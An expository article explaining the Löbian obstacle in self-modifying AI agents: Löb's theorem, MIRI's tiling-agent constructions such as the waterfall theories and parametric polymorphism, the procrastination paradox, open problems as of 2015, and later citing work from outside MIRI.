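# Why the Löbian obstacle and tiling agents drew little work from outside MIRI

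## The problem: an agent that must trust the successor it builds

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-improving artificial agents. It arises for an agent that takes an action only after proving, in a fixed system of formal logic, that the action serves its goal. Such an agent might build a successor or rewrite its own program, and the natural design for the new agent has the same proof requirement in the same logic. A human who trusts the logic would see nothing wrong with this design. The first agent cannot approve it by the same reasoning, because it would have to prove that whatever its logic proves is true, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself.

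Researchers who study "tiling agents" look for agent designs that avoid the Löbian obstacle. The name refers to a chain of agents, each approving a successor much like itself, as tiles repeat across a floor. A successor is any agent that another agent builds or becomes by modifying itself. The subject took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From 2013 onward, MIRI's staff and a small circle around them made most of the attempts to get around the obstacle, while logicians, computer scientists and AI researchers elsewhere contributed little. There are several competing explanations for this, and judging them requires knowing what a newcomer needs in order to work on the problem.

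### MIRI's question in 2013

MIRI was then new to mathematical research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a charitable funder's record of a discussion from October 2013, a MIRI representative describes a move from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow there. The title page of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book that MIRI published, lists his subjects as "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. Tiling concerns both subjects, because an AI that starts out with good goals and then rewrites itself a thousand times needs some way to preserve those goals through every rewrite.

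Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which MIRI posted on its website as a draft. Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), where he said it was about 20,000 words long and intended for "mathematicians or the highly mathematically literate". He also credited two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012, where Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the results, and another in April 2013.

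The paper is about when an agent's way of making decisions will lead it to approve building a highly similar agent, including one with similar goals. Abram Demski, who later worked on the problem at MIRI, gives a cleaner definition in *Seeking Collaborators*, under which a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change them when predecessor and successor both have them. The properties people care about here are safety properties. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) applies the word to the agents themselves, which tile when they approve building successors similar to themselves.

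Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat building another machine and editing one's own code as the same act. In their model the agent is part of its environment, and an action determines both what happens outside (a robot arm moves) and what state the agent is in afterwards. A future version of the agent is then one more object in the world whose behaviour the present version has to reason about. Even leaving the code alone counts as choosing a successor, namely an identical one. This makes the obstacle more serious, because an agent that cannot approve a successor of its own kind has trouble with small patches that leave nearly everything in place as well as with radical redesigns, and Fallenstein and Soares expect small patches to be the usual case.

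### Why the parent cannot check the successor's actions one by one

An agent that builds a smarter successor (the parent) cannot decide whether to trust it by predicting and checking everything it will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a survey of this research by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that a parent able to predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and calls reasoning that respects it Vingean reflection. In Vingean reflection, the parent reasons about the successor's general properties without predicting its particular actions.

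People already trust reasoning whose results they cannot predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves. But according to *Vingean reflection*, an encyclopedia-style article on the idea, they looked at how the program searched through possible continuations and reached a justified but abstract belief that it was playing to win. People can also trust their own future thinking in this way. The article gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She cannot know what her thoughts will be, or she would not need the minute, but she expects them to be aimed at winning the game.

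In the formal work, the principle becomes a rule about quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The parent may prove that every action its successor takes has a certain property, but the proof may not depend on knowing which action comes next. Soares (2013), in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, gives the example of a parent that reads the successor's design and verifies that the motors run only when the control system receives a valid proof. The rule allows this kind of check but doesn't allow the parent to simulate the successor to see what it does.

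MIRI modelled reasoning as formal proof, though its papers admit that nobody there expected real machines to base all their behaviour on it. It argued that research had to start from some exact model of abstract reasoning, and that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected payoff, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. MIRI presented formal proof as the best model available at the time. Fallenstein and Soares add that logic, while a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and they think a self-improving AI would probably use it where it wanted very high confidence in some property of its next version. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post on related problems, gives a more modest reason. Mathematicians understand deductive logic very well and had no comparable understanding of how to assign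 probabilities to logical statements, so MIRI studied self-reference in deductive logic. It conceded that the problems might disappear in a probabilistic setting, and much of the later doubt about the subject's relevance comes from that concession.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

The obstacle needs only a little logic, most of it more than half a century old.

A formal theory is a set of axioms in an exact language, with rules for deriving further sentences from them. A computer must be able to check any alleged derivation. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, which has axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. It proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and a great deal of number theory.

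Peano arithmetic is officially about numbers, but it can express claims about proofs as well. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can give each string a code number. "There is a proof of φ in T" then becomes "there is a number that stands in a certain computable relation to the code of φ", which is an ordinary arithmetical statement. Logicians write it □φ and call □ the provability predicate. It obeys three conditions:

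- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify that it is there.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Provable steps chain together.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition over again, now as a theorem inside T.

One would like to add □φ → φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. These statements, one for each sentence φ, make up the soundness schema of T. Where φ has a free variable for a number or an action, the schema covers all values of the variable at once. Anyone who relies on Peano arithmetic believes its soundness schema, usually without having thought about it.

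Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 already shows that T, if consistent, cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema. A consistent T cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T never proves a contradiction. This statement is equivalent to the instance "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because 0 = 1 is false.

Löb's theorem extends this from the absurd sentence to every sentence whatever:

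If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that T already proves. For example, a mathematician will readily say that if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), then the conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that conditional unless it also proves the conjecture.

The proof is short enough to give in full, and Soares goes through it line by line in his walkthrough. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies, for any φ, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Then:

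1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by the first condition.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by the second condition.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second condition again.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □φ → φ. This is the assumption of the theorem.
8. T ⊢ □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ L, because line 8 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
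10. T ⊢ □L, by the first condition.
11. T ⊢ φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The argument works for any sentence φ and depends little on arithmetic. It applies to any operator that satisfies the three conditions, provided the language allows a sentence like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) uses this to show that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers build their models of agents, become inconsistent once the agents can form self-referential sentences. The problem therefore extends beyond MIRI's choice of formalism, though it is still limited to agents whose beliefs obey exact logical laws.

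### Where the parent's argument breaks

Suppose a parent agent's goal G is that a certain button gets pressed, and let Good(a) be the statement that action a achieves G. The 2013 paper uses a slightly weaker condition that also accepts actions with no important consequences, so an idle successor counts as harmless. The parent takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of Good(b), and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

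1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that building it is good.
2. The parent reads the successor's source code. The code permits an action only when a proof accompanies it, and T can establish this by inspection. So T proves: for every action a, if the successor takes a, then □Good(a).
3. What the parent wants is the same statement without the box: for every action a, if the successor takes a, then Good(a). Together with some ordinary facts about the surroundings, this would show that building the successor is good.
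4. The step from one to the other is □Good(a) → Good(a), for every a. This is the soundness schema of T for statements about G.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves the schema for these statements only if T already proves Good(a) for every a.

The last line applies to every action on the list, so if one of them is to throw the button into the sea, T must prove that doing so gets the button pressed. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent cannot get past the fourth step unless T proves this, and a theory that proves this is useless as a guide to action.

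The Vingean principle matters more here than it may seem to, because the parent must accept in advance proofs that nobody has found yet, about actions it cannot list. If the parent knew that its successor would take a particular action a, and had the successor's proof of Good(a), it could check the proof and conclude Good(a) directly, without appealing to soundness. Löb's theorem does not prevent T from accepting a proof that has actually been produced. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the same gap in terms of delegation. An agent can manage to sanction a second agent's judgement that a given action is permissible, but giving general permission to act requires the first agent to affirm that every such judgement the second might ever make is correct.

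The designers can construct a T that includes the missing schema as an axiom, but Löb's theorem shows that such a theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares work out what that would mean in a fuller model. Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be "do nothing", and a clever component, the suggester, that they do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and falls back otherwise. This design is appealing because anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that the agent never does worse than its fallback.

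Suppose this agent proposes to become a new agent of the same type, with a new suggester and a new fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares show that the agent's verifier will approve the change under three assumptions. T must correctly describe what the rewrite does, the new fallback must be at least as good as the old one, and anything the new verifier accepts must be at least as good as the new fallback. The first two assumptions are about the environment, and the third is the soundness schema again. Adding that schema to T as an axiom would, by Löb's theorem, let T prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so a verifier using T would approve any action.

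They also describe the failure without formal logic, as the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent needs only enough trust in its successor's reasoning to fall into this paradox. An agent built on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, escapes it because of the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back, which made the problem much harder than just finding a way for the agent to trust itself.

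Fallenstein and Soares use the paradox as their main evidence that the problem is not limited to proofs, because a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and colleagues ran into it in almost the same form. However, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that Stuart Armstrong had already pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle itself does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

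Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design from outside MIRI, directly faces the obstacle. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. In the terms of Fallenstein and Soares, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to carry on as it is. For the reason already given, a Gödel machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. More strangely, it also cannot prove that carrying on would be worse than rewriting, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent verifier accepts any proposal, including the best possible one. The obstacle therefore affected an established computer scientist's design for self-improving AI, and researchers who worked on that design had at least one reason to read MIRI's papers.

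### A stack of theories that runs out

The simplest repair is to have the successor use a weaker theory than the parent's. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness schema, but it doesn't prevent a stronger theory from proving that schema for T.

Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema of T0 as axioms, and let T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema of T1. Each schema refers only to the theory one level down, not to the theory that contains it, so the argument of the last section does not apply.

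Suppose the first agent has T2 and considers a successor that acts on proofs in T1. The first agent derives from the successor's code that the successor takes an action a only if T1 proves Good(a). T2 includes the axiom "if T1 proves Good(a), then Good(a)", so the first agent concludes that the successor takes only good actions, and approves it. The second agent, which has T1, approves a third with T0 in the same way. The stack has no theory below T0, so the chain ends after three generations. The third agent can still act, but it cannot use this argument to approve a fourth agent, or even a small patch to itself.

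A taller stack of theories allows more rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC instead of Peano arithmetic and give their agent T7, which lets it rewrite itself seven times. Soares compares the dwindling supply of rewrites to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide. An infinite stack doesn't remove the limit. One can define a theory that includes the soundness schemas of T0, T1, T2 and all the rest, but the successor must then run on a particular theory in the list, say the one numbered a million, which leaves only finitely many rewrites. Extending the stack through the ordinals (the numbers with which mathematicians count past infinity) doesn't remove it either, because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

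Each step down reduces what the agent can prove, as well as the number of steps left. Soares illustrates this with the hydra game, in which a player chops heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut. Surprisingly, the player always wins, whatever the strategy. Peano arithmetic proves this for any given height of hydra, but it does not prove the general statement that the player wins at every height. Adding the soundness schema makes the general statement provable, because the new theory can prove that Peano arithmetic proves every case and that what Peano arithmetic proves is true. An agent that moves from T1 to T0 therefore gives up theorems. Its descendants might have faster hardware and better search methods, but they would still be unable to prove things that their ancestor could, which is awkward in a model of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff already had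 constructions that avoid the descent, though each has its own peculiarities.

### What counts as work from outside

Many people read about the obstacle, wrote about it or argued over it online, but that attention is weak evidence of whether a research field was forming. A stricter measure is the number of outside extensions, meaning new results, tools or applications that build on the work and come from people who were not MIRI staff, contractors, interns or regular collaborators. Soares's walkthrough of December 2013 is useful but does not count, because it explains other people's results. The contributions of Barasz and Christiano do not count either, since they came through MIRI's own workshop and went into the original paper. The measure can mislead, because an institute that recruits its most capable readers will have fewer outside extensions, however attractive the problem is. Soares,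 for example, was publishing theorems on the subject under MIRI's address by May 2014.

Four explanations for the shortage are worth testing. The prerequisites may have been too heavy, since newcomers have to be comfortable with theories that reason about their own proofs before they can see why there is a problem. The problem statement may have been too unfamiliar, because it fell between logic, computer science and AI and appeared largely outside the journals read in those fields. Researchers may have found it hard to make or demonstrate progress, with no benchmark and few subproblems small enough to finish in a few months. Or they may have thought the problem had little to do with systems that learn. One commenter on the 2013 announcement suspected this, objecting that MIRI set self-modification too far apart from everything else when nearly any form of learning is already a case of it.

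## The attempted solutions and what they left to do

A solution to the obstacle must let an agent approve a successor no weaker than itself, and let that successor approve another, indefinitely. Some plausible repairs fail immediately. Suppose an agent relaxes its test and takes an action a whenever T proves C(a), where C(a) means "Good(a), or T proves C(a)". The agent would then take every action, good or bad, because T proves □C(a) → C(a) directly from the definition, and by Löb's theorem it then proves C(a) for every a. The repair looks plausible only if one assumes that a chain of such proofs has to end in Good(a), and it doesn't.

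A more careful version accepts an action a if T proves Good(a), or proves that it proves Good(a), and so on to any finite depth. This test is acceptable to anyone who trusts T, but it doesn't help the parent. The parent knows only that T proves "some depth is enough" for the successor's action, and it can't conclude that such a depth exists without assuming that T is right.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions that get past the obstacle. Both allow an unlimited line of successors whose theories never fall below a fixed minimum strength.

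### A sequence of theories with no last member

The stack of theories described earlier runs out because it has a lowest theory. One can try to avoid this with an endless sequence of theories. Let U0 be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema of U1, U1 be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema of U2, and so on. An agent using U0 could approve a successor using U1, which could approve one using U2. No theory in the sequence has its own soundness schema as an axiom.

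The theories are inconsistent anyway. Their axioms differ only in their indices, so raising every index in a U0 proof by one gives a proof in U1, and U0 is strong enough to prove this. So for any sentence φ that does not mention the theories, U0 proves that if U0 proves φ, then U1 proves φ. By the axioms of U0, φ is then true. U0 therefore proves its own soundness schema for such sentences, including 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

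Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair adds a condition to each axiom. A number is bad if it codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than Peano arithmetic. Each axiom of Un now has the form "if n is not bad and Un+1 proves φ, then φ." If ZF is consistent, no number is bad, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular number by decoding and checking it. Each agent therefore still has the whole soundness schema for its successor's theory. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement that no number is bad, because that would prove ZF consistent. Without it, U0 cannot show that raising the indices turns every proof in U0 into a proof in U1, so the argument for inconsistency fails.

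The failure of one argument does not show that the theories are consistent, so their consistency needs its own proof. Let S be Peano arithmetic with a little extra machinery for talking about which of its sentences are true. Inside S, suppose that U0 proves a contradiction. The axioms of arithmetic are true, so the first false line in that proof must be one of the conditional axioms. Such an axiom is false only if 0 is not bad and U1 proves something false. The same reasoning applies to U1, so 1 is not bad and U2 proves something false, and so on through all the numbers. Hence S proves that if U0 is inconsistent, no number is bad, which means that ZF is consistent. If U0 really were inconsistent, S could check the contradiction and would then prove ZF consistent, which it is too weak to do. So U0 is consistent.

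The drawback is that U0 proves a falsehood. If we assume inside U0 that no number is bad, raising the indices works for every proof and the contradiction returns. So U0 proves that some number is bad, although for each particular number it also proves that the number is not bad. An agent using U0 would be certain that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually find one. Changing the definition of "bad" to concern proofs in Peano arithmetic instead of ZF doesn't help, because Löb's theorem then makes all the theories inconsistent.

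In *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, his July 2015 write-up of a MIRI workshop, Abram Demski calls this construction Marcello's waterfall, after Herreshoff. He credits the ideas in the write-up to the other participants and to earlier work.

### The button that nobody presses

The defect that gives an agent a false belief about set theory also brings back the procrastination paradox, so it matters even if the agent never works on set theory. Suppose the agent that wants a button pressed at some time uses the waterfall. On day n it acts on proofs in Un, and it presses the button unless it finds a proof in Un that some successor will press it on a later day.

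1. Un can establish from the source code what the next day's agent does. Either that agent presses the button, or it has a proof in Un+1 that a still later agent will.
2. If the next day's agent presses the button, then someone presses it after day n.
3. If the next day's agent has a proof, then the proof is right, because Un contains the soundness schema of Un+1. So again someone presses the button after day n.
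4. Un therefore proves that someone presses the button after day n.
5. The agent on day n finds this proof and leaves the button alone.

The same proof exists for every n, so no agent ever presses the button. The theories don't contradict themselves outright, because none of them proves that the button is pressed on any particular day. For any given day, Peano arithmetic can verify that that day's agent waits.

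A theory like this has only nonstandard models, meaning that it can be true only of number systems that contain infinitely large numbers as well as 0, 1, 2 and the rest. The day on which someone presses the button is one of those infinitely large numbers. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013), a short note from a MIRI workshop that December, reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. If an infinite series of theories extends Peano arithmetic and each proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. The five steps above in effect prove this, since they don't rely on any facts about bad numbers. So no cleverer condition on the axioms can give the theories in the waterfall a standard model, as long as each theory contains the full soundness schema of the next.

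Not everyone thought the paradox was worth solving. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, pointed out that it needs an endless line of agents. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in some quantity that runs down with each successor, one of the agents will press the button. One answer is that a person sees at once, even with unlimited time, that passing the job on forever will not get it done, so an agent that misses this lacks some ordinary piece of reasoning. The objection also fits the later repairs, one of which works by giving the agent something that runs down.

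### Trusting the successor only about what never happens

Fallenstein found a different way to keep the endless sequence that required less trust. Fallenstein and Soares report in their 2014 paper that there is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things, each containing part of the next one's soundness schema. That part covers sentences of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t", where a computer could check the claim for any given t. Their example of such a claim is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world".

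Such sentences are easier to trust because only the consistency of the successor's theory matters. Suppose a theory that includes Peano arithmetic proves that a disaster never happens, but the disaster does happen at some time. Peano arithmetic can verify this by computing what the world does up to that time, so the theory would also prove that the disaster happens, and would be inconsistent. An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can therefore believe any such sentence the theory proves, without trusting the theory in general, and the Procrastination Theorem does not apply.

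This appears to be the design that Demski lists as the consistency waterfall, and he reports that it escapes the procrastination paradox. The design does not cover the claim "Someone eventually presses the button", because no amount of waiting could refute it. The argument above therefore fails at step 3, and the agent has no proof that it may wait. However, in its basic form, the design lets an agent trust its successors to avoid things but not to achieve anything by an unspecified date.

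Fallenstein and Soares recover some of the lost ground by discounting, that is, by giving rewards at later times less weight. Let u(a, t) be the expected reward at time t if the agent now takes action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let w(t) be the weight of time t, with weights that add up to a finite total, and let f be the fallback action. The agent wants to know whether a is at least as good as f, meaning

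Σ w(t)·u(a, t) ≥ Σ w(t)·u(f, t),

where both sums run over all future times. An infinite sum is not something a computer can check by adding up terms. But the inequality is equivalent to the claim that the following holds for all times M and N:

(rewards of a up to M) + (all the weight after M) ≥ (rewards of f up to N).

The left side counts the best possible reward at every moment after M, so it may overestimate the value of the action. The possible overestimate shrinks as M grows, so if a is worse than f, some pair of times will show the difference. If the rewards, the weights and their total are computable rational numbers, each case is a finite computation, so the whole claim has the "for every" form that the construction can handle. An agent that reasons this way also has a reason to press the button soon, because a late press is worth less.

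As in the original waterfall, parent and successor never use the same theory, because the indices always rise. The agent must therefore keep rewriting itself to stay trustworthy to its past self, even when it has nothing it wants to change.

### A number the agent cannot pin down

The other construction in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. It starts from a theory that is true of the ordinary whole numbers, such as Peano arithmetic, and adds a new symbol κ that stands for some whole number. Call the enlarged theory K. It has one new axiom for each sentence φ:

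If κ > 0 and K proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

K contains no other information about κ. For a sentence that does not mention κ, the axiom is the soundness schema with the condition that κ is greater than zero. Since K cannot prove that κ is greater than zero, it cannot derive the schema without that condition, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

The consistency proof is by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, because their condition fails. If all the axioms of K are true when κ is n, then so is everything K proves. So when κ is n + 1, anything K proves holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, which is what the new axioms require. Hence K is true of the ordinary numbers whatever value κ has. Unlike the waterfall theories, K does not prove that set theory is inconsistent.

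To use K, an agent has to state its goal in terms of a number of steps. Suppose it takes an action only if K proves that things will stay safe for the next κ steps, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the parent checks directly that the one step of building the successor is safe. After that, the successor acts only on proofs in K of safety for κ steps, and the axioms let the parent conclude that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the first step, this gives the parent its proof of safety for κ steps. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and since κ could be any number, an outside observer can conclude that the line of agents is safe for any number of steps.

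This design avoids the procrastination paradox. An agent that considers leaving the button to its successor has to cover the case where κ is 0, in which the axioms don't establish whether the successor's proof is right. So it has no proof that waiting is acceptable. κ serves as the decreasing quantity, and the agent doesn't need to know its starting value.

It is unclear what κ in this construction would represent in an agent's picture of the world, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe K. The construction also lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself only about goals that lose nothing important when κ drops by one. "The system stays safe for κ steps" is such a goal, because the drop matches the step already taken.

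### Large cardinals in place of the number

Model polymorphism applies the same method to stronger theories. Demski treats it as a new name for parametric polymorphism. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) credit the technique to Fallenstein and Soares's survey of January 2015. They also describe a version they implemented in a proof assistant, which uses a supply of very large infinite sets in place of κ.

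Their illustration is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. There is a simple solution if every update has to leave the replacement mechanism alone. The system requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and it checks that the new version's mechanism is the same as the old one. The designers, who can reason in a stronger theory than the system does, then need to establish only once that the mechanism's proofs are right. This covers many practical cases, but the hard problem returns when an update may also change the mechanism, including the proof checker.

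For that case, Fallenstein and Kumar use strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that a set of that size can serve as a model of set theory. Set theory cannot prove that any exist, though set theorists often assume they do. Let A(t) be the statement that there are t different ones. If A(t + 1) is true, the largest provides a model in which A(t) is true. Everything that follows from A(t) is also true in that model, and Fallenstein and Kumar show how to carry the conclusion back to the world outside it. So someone who assumes A(t + 1) may trust any proof that assumes only A(t).

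The operating system now installs a new version v only if it has a proof that, for every t, A(t) implies that v and its later versions behave safely for t updates. If A(t + 1) holds, any version the original system installs is safe for t updates, because it comes with such a proof. The original system is therefore safe for t + 1 updates, given that its designers have checked everything in it except the replacement mechanism. Each additional update requires one more cardinal. Because the proof covers every t, the new version can require the same kind of proof for its own replacement, and no version has to use a weaker theory than the one before.

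A guarantee for every number of updates needs A(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinite size, and that other set-theoretical work has assumed the same. A logician would probably accept that assumption, but an engineer would have to trust that an assumption about infinite sets is a reasonable basis for the safety of an operating system.

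### What was still open in 2015

Fallenstein and Soares end their 2014 paper by calling a fully satisfying solution an open problem. The survey *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI released on 15 January 2015, sets the larger aim of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, written at about the same time, Soares and Fallenstein describe the results so far as partial solutions in toy models and list the Löbian obstacle among the open technical problems.

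The agenda also shows how far the toy models were from the intended use. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, which programmers might verify against rules of engagement with existing methods, to an artificial general that must run a whole war and devise unexpected strategies. In the button and safety examples, the goal is already a sentence of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein concede in a footnote that an agent which reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but take too much computation to derive) would also reason well about its successors. Studying successors separately was a precaution against human error in designing that reasoning.

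By the summer of 2015, it was also unclear what remained to be solved. Demski observes that researchers had presented the subject as a matter of avoiding both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and that model polymorphism and the consistency waterfall each do this. Nobody at the workshop thought these approaches were enough, but Demski found the dissatisfaction "insufficiently articulated". The participants therefore looked for harder tests, and his post describes three.

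In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that requires a lot of computation. It sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, work through the decision and take action a. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it should be able to take a too without repeating the computation. None of the designs allows this. A waterfall agent trusts its successors, which use a different theory, but not its copies. An agent with model polymorphism trusts copies about future decisions but not about the present one, because a copy's proof that an action is safe for κ steps lets the agent conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1. The copy decides at the same moment as the agent, so no step has passed and the agent still needs a guarantee for κ steps.

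The notebook problem is about whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. An agent proves a difficult theorem φ, runs short of memory and writes φ in a notebook without the proof. When it reads the entry a week later, it knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it concludes that φ is provable (□φ). Because of Löb's theorem, it can't then conclude φ. Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on "it is provable that φ" as though it were φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem or the original obstacle.

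The AI suicide problem is closest to the original subject. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that it will be safe in the future, and may then prefer to shut itself down. Waterfall agents avoid this only by replacing themselves with a slightly different successor whenever they examine their own code. Model polymorphism avoids the problem because it lets an agent trust exactly the program it is already running.

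Model polymorphism does at least as well as either waterfall on these tests, but people disagreed about the tests, so the results did not settle which approach was best. One reader of Demski's post argued that an agent should fail the imitation problem. If a perfect predictor told an agent that passed the problem that it was about to take some action, the agent would infer that the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was. Demski responded by requiring that the copy had reached its decision without imitating anyone. The same reader thought model polymorphism was on the right track because they wanted every decision to rest on some agent having actually done the checking.

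Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view. He argued that model polymorphism failed the suicide test in spirit, because the agent could trust its later self only for being later. In his view, the agent still wanted to modify its successors, and the passage of time happened to make the modification it wanted. Demski recorded the objection and wrote that he did not know how to state a stronger test that would satisfy it. Variants kept appearing. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a transfinite form of parametric polymorphism from May 2014 and a design based on logics that tolerate contradictions from April 2015. A newcomer that summer could study several working constructions and learn exactly what was wrong with each, but could not learn from their builders what a better one would have to do.

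## Who took the work up outside MIRI

As of 6 December 2026, a text search of the preprint server arXiv finds seven papers that cite Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft. The true number is higher, because the search is incomplete and leaves out most journals, theses and blog posts. It also misses papers that cite a later MIRI report instead of the draft, as Fallenstein and Kumar's does. Two surveys, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), list both Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and the *Vingean Reflection* report among their references.

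Four of the seven publications only mention the draft. In another, a book, Bill Hibbard discusses the obstacle and argues that real agents will not face it. The remaining two, by Nik Weaver and Seth Ahrenbach, extend the work with new logical systems. None of the seven uses one of the 2013 constructions as a tool for something else.

### The papers that mention it

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), on the limits of checking proofs and programs, lists the draft in its references. The other three mentions date from July to October 2026 and come from research on self-improving AI systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, covers tiling agents and Vingean reflection in one sentence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) names the Löbian obstacle as one of two formal limits on self-improvement, then replaces exact self-verification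 with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, come closest to MIRI's question in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They study a "gate", a program that accepts or rejects each update an AI system proposes to itself. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then gives the wrong answer if accepted and the right one if rejected. The result still holds if the gate can flip coins and err up to a third of the time. A reliable gate is possible with a fixed testing budget and a finite list of proposals, but it is reliable only relative to the score on the bounded test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while the true score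 falls.

Their proof uses Stephen Kleene's standard theorem about self-referential programs and doesn't require any of MIRI's constructions. The result also doesn't rule out a tiling agent, because a gate can be perfectly safe even if it rejects some good updates, and an agent that acts only on proofs is such a gate.

### Hibbard's argument that the obstacle is avoidable

Hibbard devotes a few pages of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) to the problem. He summarises the obstacle and argues that it arises only for theories about infinite sets, which an agent in a finite universe does not need.

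The argument starts from an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which Hibbard takes to imply that the universe can hold at most about 10^124 bits of information over the next trillion years. Any statement about a successor and its surroundings then concerns finitely many things. In a finite domain, "for every x" means a long list of cases joined by "and", and "there exists an x" means a list joined by "or". Anyone with enough time can write out the lists and calculate whether the statement is true. A theory of this kind is consistent and proves or disproves every statement in its language. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply, because the sentence that expresses a theory's consistency is about infinitely many possible proofs, and a finite domain can't contain them all.

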